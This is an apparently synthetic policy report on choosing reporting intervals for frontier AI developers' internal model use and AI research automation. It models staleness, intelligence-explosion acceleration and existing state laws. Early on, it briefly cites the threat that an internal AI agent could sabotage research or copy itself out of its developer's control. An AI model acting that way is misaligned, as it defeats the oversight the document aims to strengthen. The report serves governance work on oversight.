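# Setting Reporting Schedules for Internal AI Research That May Outpace Them

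## What developers report and where delay enters

Companies that build the most advanced AI models increasingly use them to build the next model. Several laws and proposals call for these companies to report this work to a government agency at set times. Choosing those times is difficult because AI may speed up the research that produces better AI. If it does, a report that was accurate when written can be badly out of date by the time an official reads it.

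### Internal deployment and research automation

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, often before any public release and sometimes without one. Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, defined it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development by counting a model as deployed once it performs tasks the company relies on. They acknowledge that the line is hard to draw in practice, since a model can move from experiment into daily use without anyone deciding to launch it.

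The version of a model that staff use often differs from the one customers eventually get. Companies keep "helpful-only" variants, which lack the training that makes a public model refuse dangerous requests. They may also let internal models read and change private code and start training runs, which a public chatbot can't do on the company's servers.

The period of purely internal use varies a lot. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) give about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. For GPT-5, they could establish only that outside testers had the model for three weeks, so the internal period may have been longer. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April.

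Research automation is the share of AI research and development work that AI systems do instead of people, together with how independently they do it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work roughly between research engineers and research scientists. Research engineers write the code for experiments, find bugs, monitor training runs and assemble data. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. AI took over engineering tasks sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into the company's main codebase, while people kept a clear advantage in choosing which problems to work on. The balance can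 shift quickly. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's own index.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation from the American advocacy group ARI, would have companies report to the government how much computing power goes to autonomous AI work and what fraction of the output a person examines.

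### Why a government would want to know before release

Outsiders can learn about a released product without its maker's cooperation, because users complain about it, researchers probe it, competitors take it apart and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so an agency learns only what the company chooses, or is obliged, to disclose.

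METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that the risks begin before a model's release. If so, waiting until release to report them is too late. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, notes that an AI agent inside a company could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control, and that a test just before launch does not address misbehaviour during training or internal use. It compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where governments demand strong security long before anyone has a product to sell. Delaney and colleagues add that an employee with access to an unrestricted model could misuse or steal it.

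Toner and colleagues describe two further worries that research automation raises. People see less of the research as AI does more of it, and faster progress leaves everyone, including the company's own executives, less time to notice a problem and intervene. ARI concludes that the best time to set up disclosure is early, because human supervision shrinks as automation grows.

Competition gives a company with a better model a reason to release it, since the company will want to sell it. In Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, researchers said that the best internal models were probably only one release ahead of the public ones, because investors reward a visible lead. The shorter internal periods of some later models fit that account. But even a one-release lead matters if the unreleased model is doing the research. The incentive to release may also weaken. Delaney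 and colleagues expect companies to hesitate before releasing a model that would speed up their rivals' research too. Anthropic has already declined to make Mythos Preview generally available, though its stated reason was the danger of cyberattacks.

### The intelligence explosion

The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, in which AI would speed up AI progress so sharply that years of advances would take months or less. The statistician and early computer scientist I. J. Good used the phrase in 1964. AI systems take over some of the work of AI research, which makes the research faster. It then yields better AI systems that can take over more of the work and do it better. As long as nothing slows this loop, each improvement comes sooner than the last. The loop doesn't require new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a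 version in which the hardware stays fixed and all the gains come from better training methods, better data and more efficient programs.

Several things could slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Researchers pick the easy improvements first, so later ones take more effort. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Anthropic also reported that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing much more code. Forethought weighed these factors and concluded that the feedback would probably outweigh them, and that dramatically more advanced systems could follow within months of full automation. That conclusion rests on a simple economic model and limited data about how much harder AI research is getting.

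Participants in the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe broadly agreed that all of this was possible but disagreed about how likely it was. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the matter, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how research works and can interpret the same data differently. An agency may therefore get no agreed warning that fast progress has begun. If its schedule works only when progress is slow, the agency is in effect relying on one side of the dispute being right.

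### From a change to a response

Total delay is the time from a change inside the company to a government action that responds to it. It builds up in five places, and the reporting rules control only some of them.

The first delay is the *detection delay*, the time before the company itself notices that the pace of research has changed. A company can install a model without knowing how it has affected that pace. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that the company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, with a little more training or a new tool. By March it may be a substantially different system, although no single adjustment looked important. Measurement also takes time. To build its index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and other internal documents, had Claude judge how far AI had automated them, and published the result in mid-September.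 Asking staff is quicker but less reliable. Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees in March 2026 on how much more they produced with AI, and concluded that the true gain was probably somewhat smaller than the employees thought.

The next delay is the *waiting time* until a report is due. With regular reports, its length is mostly a matter of luck. It ranges from almost nothing, for a change just before a reporting period ends, to nearly the whole reporting interval (the fixed time between two regular reports), for a change just after.

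The next stage is *preparation time*, when staff collect the figures, run or repeat tests, and get the lawyers and executives to sign. When a particular event obliges the company to report, a filing deadline limits this stage by setting how long the company has to report the event after discovering it.

The *reading delay* lasts from the report's arrival until someone at the agency understands it, which can be long after they first open it. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff had extensive access to private data but still found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. An agency official with only a summary has less information than either group.

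The last delay is the *decision delay*, the time the agency takes to settle on a response and carry it out. Emergency powers can shorten it. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order to halt a dangerous activity would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would want substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Officials who have only a quarterly summary might well spend weeks collecting that evidence before they were willing to issue the order.

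A voluntary case gives some idea of how long the delay can be. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had on 15 July. METR's outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR presumably reached that view some time before it published, so insiders took less than 113 days. Everyone else waited the full 113 days for an opinion that involved no government action.

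### A model that arrives the day after the report

Suppose a company files its quarterly report on day 0, covering a period that closed three weeks earlier. On day 1, the company starts using a much stronger model internally, and its research teams begin handing the model work they used to do themselves. The quarterly schedule is realistic, but the other time periods below are fairly optimistic assumptions.

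| Step | Delay | Days taken | Finished on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model enters internal use | none | 0 | 1 |
| The company notices how much research has sped up | Detection delay | 14 | 15 |
| The reporting period closes | Waiting time | 55 | 70 |
| The company prepares and files the report | Preparation time | 21 | 91 |
| The agency reads and understands it | Reading delay | 14 | 105 |
| The agency decides and acts | Decision delay | 30 | 135 |

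The total delay is 134 days, even though nobody in the example missed a deadline or hid anything. For most of that time, the agency holds a recent-looking report that describes the company before the new model existed. Staleness, the age of the newest information the agency has read, measures this problem. Just before officials finish the second report on day 105, their newest information is 126 days old, because the earlier period closed 21 days before day 0. Just after they finish, it is 35 days old, because the new report stops at day 70. Preparation and reading take those 35 days, so staleness never falls below that, however diligent everyone is, and it grows by a full quarter before officials finish the next report.

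The company almost certainly knew on day 0 that the model was coming, but a report that covers only the past quarter would leave that out. This is a design flaw that the agency could not fix by working faster.

Officials may learn about a model from the news before they receive a report on it. If Anthropic had filed a quarterly report on 23 February 2026, the day before Mythos Preview entered internal use, the next one would have come in late May. Anthropic announced the model publicly on 7 April, so officials would have read about it in the news about six weeks before the report arrived. Without the announcement, they would have waited the full quarter.

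### Three ways to arrange the timing

Under fixed intervals, the company reports on set dates regardless of what has happened. Under triggers, it reports when a specified event or measured change occurs, without waiting for the next set date. Under continuous access, the agency has live data or inspectors on site, so it doesn't have to wait for a filing.

Kwon and Casper describe the weaknesses of each approach. Fixed dates are predictable but can fall behind a system that changes daily. Triggers follow events more closely, but they usually depend on the company's own judgment that a change was material, meaning large enough to report. Ongoing oversight suits systems without clear versions, but it places a heavier burden on the company and requires officials who can interpret what they see. The American nuclear regulator already works this way, with inspectors stationed at the plants. The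 closest equivalent in AI so far is a voluntary plan by Anthropic, which committed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to embed outside evaluators with about the same access as its internal risk teams.

Most real schemes combine scheduled reports with reports triggered by specific changes. California combines quarterly summaries with each company's own criteria for which changes to a model call for a new disclosure. Delaney and colleagues recommend an update within 14 days of a change that undermines the company's earlier safety argument, plus quarterly reports to catch small changes that add up. ARI's blueprint pairs quarterly filings with an extra filing within four business days after the company discovers a material change.

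In the example, ARI's extra filing would cut the 76 days of waiting and preparation to about six at most, and the total delay from 134 days to 64, but only if the company treats the new model as a material change. A faster filing rule would not shorten the other 58 days, which the company spends noticing the change and the agency spends reading the filing and deciding what to do.

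## How much progress can happen between two reports

Whether quarterly reports are frequent enough depends on how old the agency's information gets and how much AI progress happens in that time. The age is simple to calculate, but the amount of progress is harder to estimate because researchers disagree about whether the pace of AI research will stay roughly steady or multiply once AI systems do most of the research.

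### The age of the newest report

Let T be the reporting interval, p the preparation time and q the reading time, all in weeks, and suppose each report describes the company up to the day its period closes. Staleness is then lowest, at p + q weeks, when officials finish a report, and highest, at T + p + q weeks, just before they finish the next. Since the age climbs in a straight line between those two values, the average is halfway between them:

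average staleness = T/2 + p + q

For a quarterly schedule, T is 13 weeks. If preparation and reading take four weeks each, staleness ranges from 8 to 21 weeks and averages 14.5. An official who opens the file on a random day will typically see the company as it was more than three months earlier.

Only half of the interval between reports counts toward the average, while preparation and reading time count in full. Moving from quarterly to four-weekly reports, with everything else unchanged, would cut the average from 14.5 weeks to 10. Keeping the quarterly schedule but taking one week to prepare each report and one week to read it would cut the average to 8.5 weeks.

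The formula understates the age of any figure that is an average. If a company reports the share of work that AI did over the whole quarter, the number reflects the middle of the quarter, so it is 6.5 weeks older than the formula gives. A figure for the final week avoids this problem. The time officials need to respond adds further delay.

### What companies and evaluators have measured

The fastest-moving published figure is the share of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude leads, which rose from 1% to about 26% in five or six months. IT之家 dates the start of the rise to February 2026, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) dates the 1% starting point to March. The paper describes the measure as work that AI completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision. Nearly all of the rise fits within the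 21 weeks of maximum staleness, so on the quarterly schedule above, officials in August could still have been working from a figure of a few percent.

The projected share depends heavily on the curve fitted to the data, and two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right. A straight line through them would put the share at about 40% after one more quarter. An S-shaped curve, which new technologies often follow as they spread, would put it at about 70%.

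OpenAI has published more about the effort going into its research than about the pace of progress. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and those at the 90th percentile were spending more than $7,000.

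Kahn called the 3.1 figure "research output", which overstates it. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the figure counts how long agents run, in units of eight hours. An agent that runs all night and fails still adds to the total. OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such figures. The figure is also less useful for setting a schedule because there is no earlier value from which to calculate a rate of change.

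METR's time-horizon measure gives a rate of progress. METR records how long people take to complete a large set of tasks, then finds how long a task AI models can manage. Chan and colleagues say that this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. METR needed longer tasks because the old ones were becoming too short to measure the most capable models. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper limit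 of what METR could then measure.

The table converts these trends into change per quarter and over the maximum staleness. It also includes training efficiency, which measures how much computing power is needed to train a model to a given level. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months for it.

| Measure | Trend | Change in 13 weeks | Change in 21 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work led by AI at Anthropic | From 1% to 26% in five to six months | 12 to 15 percentage points | 20 to 24 percentage points |
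| Length of tasks AI can complete | Doubles every 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Doubles every 3 months | 2 times | 3 times |
| Training efficiency | Doubles every 4.5 months | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |

All these rows assume that the recent pace continues, but some evidence suggests it is already rising. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 assessing Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff reviewed performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. The baseline for that comparison is March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI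 in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

If that is right, a 13-week quarter at Anthropic now holds about 26 weeks of progress at the earlier pace. But Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, so the quarter could hold anywhere from 14 to 38 weeks. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times, or 18 weeks. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The study also took almost a full reporting interval.

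Anthropic had sounded more cautious in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Both claims could be true because METR compared the present pace with the past, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would be without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so research would be moving about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would.

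AI progress has sped up suddenly before, with little help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. That was about when companies turned to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. A reporting schedule therefore has to allow for sudden changes of pace even if the feedback loop proves weak.

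Some measures would miss such a change. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. This loss can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of that stage, but it does not include what reinforcement learning adds later. An agency that tracked only loss could see little change during a quarter in which the company's models became much better at programming.

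### A model of accelerating progress

Chan and colleagues also calculate what could happen after full automation, when AI systems do all the work of AI research. Their model treats the quality of AI software as a single number, A, which rises when models become more capable or need less computing power. It treats the research workforce, human or artificial, as another number, E, for effective labour. A grows at the rate

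dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

λ (lambda) describes how much extra progress comes from extra labour. At λ = 1, doubling labour would double the rate of progress. β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. At β = 1, each doubling of A would halve its percentage growth rate if labour stayed fixed.

Under full automation the workforce is itself made of AI software, so E grows with A. Suppose first that A measures how cheaply a model runs. Doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If A instead measures how cheaply a company can train a model, the same chips yield a better model and no extra copies. Chan and colleagues assume that the improvement is worth a proportional increase in researchers, and they call this assumption potentially questionable. Either way E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting that into the equation gives

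dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = cA^(λ−β+1), with c = k^λ

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If they are equal, the rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the "returns to research effort", and progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

For the actual values they average estimates that Ho and Whitfill made in 2025 from historical data on three areas of AI research. The result is λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The first takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double training efficiency today. For progress to become ten times faster, A must double log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5,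 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

| Doubling | Length (months) | Ends in month | Quarter in which it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Second |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | Third |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | Fourth |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.5 | Fifth |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | Fifth |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 | Sixth |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | Sixth |
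| 8 | 0.7 | 16.7 | Sixth |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | Sixth |

Month 0 is the moment of full automation, which has not happened yet. No doubling finishes in the first quarter after that. One finishes in each of the next three quarters, two in the fifth, and four in the sixth.

Quarterly reports would look tolerable for the first year. Software quality would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in the first quarter, 1.7 in the second, 2.0 in the third and 2.5 in the fourth. In the fifth quarter it would grow more than fourfold. The fifth report would cover events up to month 15, and if preparing and reading it took eight weeks, officials would finish it just before month 17. By then three more doublings would have ended.

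At ten times today's speed, what now takes a year of progress would take about five weeks, and a 13-week interval would hold about 2.5 years' worth. If the pace stayed there, the information in a report would be a year and a half of today's progress behind on the day officials finished the report, and four years behind at its maximum age of 21 weeks.

### How far to trust the 17 months

The figure of 17 months depends directly on the length of the first doubling. In 2025, Forethought settled on about six months, after weighing estimates of eight months for training language models and about four for running them. With a first doubling of six months, the same nine doublings take 23 months. But the model probably starts too slowly, because it begins at today's pace and includes no jump at the moment of automation. Leading developers now employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues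 calculate that one such company's computing power could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's.

The returns to research effort matter even more. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. With β held at 1.01, progress would reach tenfold speed about two and a half years after full automation if r is 1.2, and about nine months after if r is 1.9. The three 90% intervals around the estimates are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. At r = 0.73, for example, the second doubling would take about 5.4 months and the third 6.6, so a quarterly schedule would become more adequate with time.

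The estimate λ = 1.40 is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort as a reason to expect it to less than double. A bias they acknowledge could explain this. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. The size of λ matters because r determines only whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how quickly it accelerates. If both were halved, r would stay the same, but progress would reach tenfold speed after about 32 months instead of 17.

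Other weaknesses could push the estimate either way. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting the people named on published papers, which is a rough guide to how much work went into a field. Most estimates of r also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them could raise it. Economists have tested equations of this kind on fields that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold at the speeds in the table. They must fail at some point, because the doublings, if continued without limit, would add up to infinite progress by about month 19. The last rows of the table are therefore the least reliable, although they are also the strongest evidence against a quarterly schedule.

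Forethought's analysis is not independent support for the model, because Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote it, also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. That paper has other co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, who have better information than outsiders but also a stake in the subject.

### What could slow it down

The calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data, and it assumes that no research task is hard to automate. Both simplifications are reasons to expect slower progress than calculated.

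Computing power for experiments is perhaps the most serious limit. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone is not possible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Forethought has answered this kind of objection by arguing that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. That works only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers need to test ideas near full scale, better algorithms also raise what counts as full scale, and the advantage disappears. Researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, but some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, show up clearly only in large models.

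Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws on METR's study of Anthropic to argue that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra labour, with no matching acceleration in computing power, rules out the strongest form of the objection, that more labour would hardly have helped. The speed-up does not rule out a limit that begins to matter a little later, which Davidson considers more plausible. METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but the redactions make that hard for anyone else to judge. Davidson became moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion but still thought it "could go either way".

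Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues put the longest runs at three months or more, so a quarterly report could keep up with new models that each need a run of that length. But companies can also improve an existing model repeatedly after its main training. Forethought cites an analysis in which single techniques of this kind were often equivalent to a fivefold increase in training efficiency on particular tasks, and occasionally a hundredfold increase. A model could therefore improve substantially within a quarter without a new training run, though Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far such improvements can go.

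Data may also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In programming and mathematics, companies address this by having models produce their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change some code, run it and measure the result. It is less suited to fields such as biology, where the answer may have to come from a laboratory, so AI research could progress much faster than other fields.

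AI still does some tasks badly. Newsroom America describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. Kahn adds that researchers handed over very little high-level planning to AI. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

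If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, in sequence with the AI, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster, however fast the AI becomes. This limit is one reason estimates differ so much on how much overall progress speeds up when staff work faster. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strongly disagreed, and guessed that researchers working about five times faster would be enough. METR's later estimate of a twofold speed-up fits Redwood's guess better, if METR is right to credit most of it to AI.

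However, the difficult tasks might not stay difficult for long. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation that spreads fast enough can still lead to explosive progress, though that work also includes progress in hardware. They concede that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would slow everything else. The November test results don't settle the question either, since they cover only that month's models.

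Companies might also slow down on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to depend increasingly on whether companies can monitor their models with confidence, and wrote in September that voluntary slowdowns should become common. Anthropic expects its automation figures to change if developers coordinate on pace. An agency could not base a schedule on voluntary slowdowns, because a company could end one between two reports.

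### What each view implies for a quarterly schedule

A third possibility, between today's pace and an explosion, is that full automation makes research faster once and the acceleration then stops. Even in that case, Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times faster. The table shows how much progress, measured at today's pace, would happen between quarterly reports and over the maximum staleness of 21 weeks.

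| View of future progress | In 13 weeks | In 21 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace continues | 3 months | 5 months |
| Two to three times faster, then steady | 6 to 9 months | 10 to 15 months |
| Ten times faster | 2.5 years | 4 years |

If today's pace continues, quarterly reporting is defensible. Officials would at worst be about one doubling of training efficiency behind, and a rule for reporting unusual events could cover most of what they missed. Quarterly reporting is harder to defend if progress speeds up once, by two to three times. Even without explosive progress, officials could then be relying on information that is effectively a year old, and Davidson thinks society could not cope with even that pace. If progress instead jumps and then fades, because r is below 1, officials would be furthest behind just after automation and the gap would then shrink.

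On the accelerating path, a quarterly schedule would work reasonably well for most of the first year after full automation but become close to useless around the sixth quarter. Officials would have trouble spotting this in the early reports soon enough to shorten the interval, because the first signs would be faint. Nine months after full automation, progress in the model is about 1.9 times as fast as at the start. METR's estimate for Anthropic was similar, and even after 11 weeks of privileged access its range extended down to 1.1, which is barely any acceleration. By month 15 the speed-up would be nearly fivefold and hard to mistake, but officials who needed eight weeks to receive and read the evidence would have it only around month 17, when the pace reaches ten times today's.

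## Choosing the interval for regular reports

Most American laws and bills on internal AI use set the reporting interval at three months. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that AI developers report quarterly, and California, New York and Illinois have since written the same interval into law. The legislative findings in California's statute call for "timely" information but don't explain why three months is timely. Legislators may have chosen the interval because it is familiar from company accounts, but the pace of AI research is unrelated to the accounting calendar.

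### What each interval can show

The table compares four intervals. It assumes, as before, that each report takes eight weeks in total to prepare and read. It also assumes that the reported measure doubles every 4.5 months, as training efficiency does now.

| Interval | Maximum age of the information | Growth between two reports | Time from the first report to the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 60 weeks | 6.3 times | 2 years |
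| Six-monthly | 34 weeks | 2.5 times | 1 year |
| Quarterly | 21 weeks | 1.6 times | 6 months |
| Monthly | 12 weeks | 1.2 times | 2 months |

The last column matters for spotting trends, because officials need two reports to see how fast a measure is growing and a third to see whether the growth is speeding up.

Annual reports suit questions that change slowly or take a long time to examine, such as whether a company follows its own safety procedures. They are a poor way to track internal models, because the six weeks in which Anthropic used Mythos Preview before announcing it, or even GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI, could fall entirely between two reports.

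A six-monthly schedule leaves time for a serious outside study, like METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic. But the share of work that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26%, and almost all of that rise could fall between two such reports. Officials would see only the share at the start and end, so they couldn't tell a steady rise from a sudden jump in the last month. Quarterly reports would give them one more measurement in between.

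Monthly reports would catch a change of pace soonest, if the figures are precise enough. Claude's share has been rising by four or five percentage points a month. If Anthropic could measure the share only to within five points, it could not distinguish a normal month's rise from no change. Over a quarter, the rise is 12 to 15 points, which is well above that margin of error.

Monthly reporting works better for figures that computers already log than for figures that depend on judgement or long tests. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose one logged figure in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* A company would report how much of its internal AI use runs on the models that do sensitive work such as AI research, averaged over the month before publication. They also suggest reporting benchmark scores, but warn that complex tests of AI agents are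 hard to run reliably.

Comparisons between companies depend more on whether their reports share a cut-off date than on how often they report. If one company's figures run to the end of March and another's to the end of May, the second will look about 36% ahead even if they are progressing identically. Setting the same cut-off date for every covered developer would remove this difference with almost no extra work.

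### Intervals in force and proposed

California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the company specifies in writing.

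That second option gives companies a lot of freedom, because the statute doesn't define "reasonable" and a company needs nobody's consent to choose a longer interval. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, have nearly the same clause but require the agency to agree to any other schedule. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the signed Illinois law kept this requirement. Neither state's clause by itself lets the agency impose an interval shorter than three months.

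The three laws limit the time between summaries but not the age of the information in them. None sets a cut-off date or a deadline for submitting a summary after an assessment. A company could arguably comply by assessing its models in early January and sending the summary at the end of March, when the information would be almost 12 weeks old. The words "any assessment" may also leave a company that made no assessment with nothing to summarise. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page through which companies file in California, repeats the statute's clause without adding specific dates.

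Congress is considering a federal version. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would require summaries at least every three months unless the company and a Commerce Department official agree on a different schedule. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier to report on them at least every six months.

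Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code's model reports must describe how a company uses a model, including to develop other models. Measure 7.6 calls for an updated report at least every six months on each of a company's most capable models on the market, unless that model has not changed. The six-month rule would apparently not cover a model that a company keeps to itself, even if that model did more of the research than any released model.

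Anthropic sets the timing of its public risk reports in its own safety policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a commitment to publish one every three to six months. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. An agency shouldn't base its own schedule on an interval that a company can change this easily.

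| Rule | Regular interval | Who can change it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 3 months | The company, in writing | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 3 months | The company, if the agency agrees | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 3 months | The company, if the agency agrees | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 3 months for companies, at most 6 for verifiers | The company, if the agency agrees; verifiers set their own | Introduced July 2026 |
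| EU Code of Practice | 6 months, for models on the market | Not open to individual companies | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | 3 to 6 months | Anthropic | Since revised |

The dates for New York and Illinois come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the bill's come from LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under the bill and all three states' laws, companies must also review their safety framework every year and publish any material modification within 30 days. The framework is the public document in which a company explains how it manages catastrophic risk. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit from 2028.

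California may go further, as its Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 mandatory transparency into automated AI research and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations, none of which sets a reporting interval.

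A cap on the share of research AI may lead would require a short reporting interval. A state might set the cap at 50%, and a company might truthfully report 45%. If the company's share were rising as fast as Anthropic's has, it would pass 50% before officials finished reading the report, and it would be between 65% and 69% by the time they finished the next quarterly report.

### Reporting at an update or after 90 days

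Charnock and colleagues propose that a company report benchmark scores at each major internal model update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. They suggest the same pattern for reports in general, except that the trigger would be any significant change in how the company uses its internal models, rather than a model update.

Suppose a company installs major updates on days 30 and 100, then makes only small adjustments. If each major update triggers a report and each report restarts the 90-day clock, the reports describe the company on days 30, 100, 190 and 280. Reports on a fixed 90-day schedule would describe it on days 90, 180 and 270. Restarting the clock requires one more report, but officials get a description of the second update as of day 100 instead of day 180.

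The rule helps much less with gradual change. The company in the example reports nothing between days 100 and 190, and with eight weeks for preparation and reading, the information still gets to be almost 21 weeks old. If the system changes a little every day, as in the case Kwon and Casper imagine, there may be no major update, and the rule becomes an ordinary quarterly schedule.

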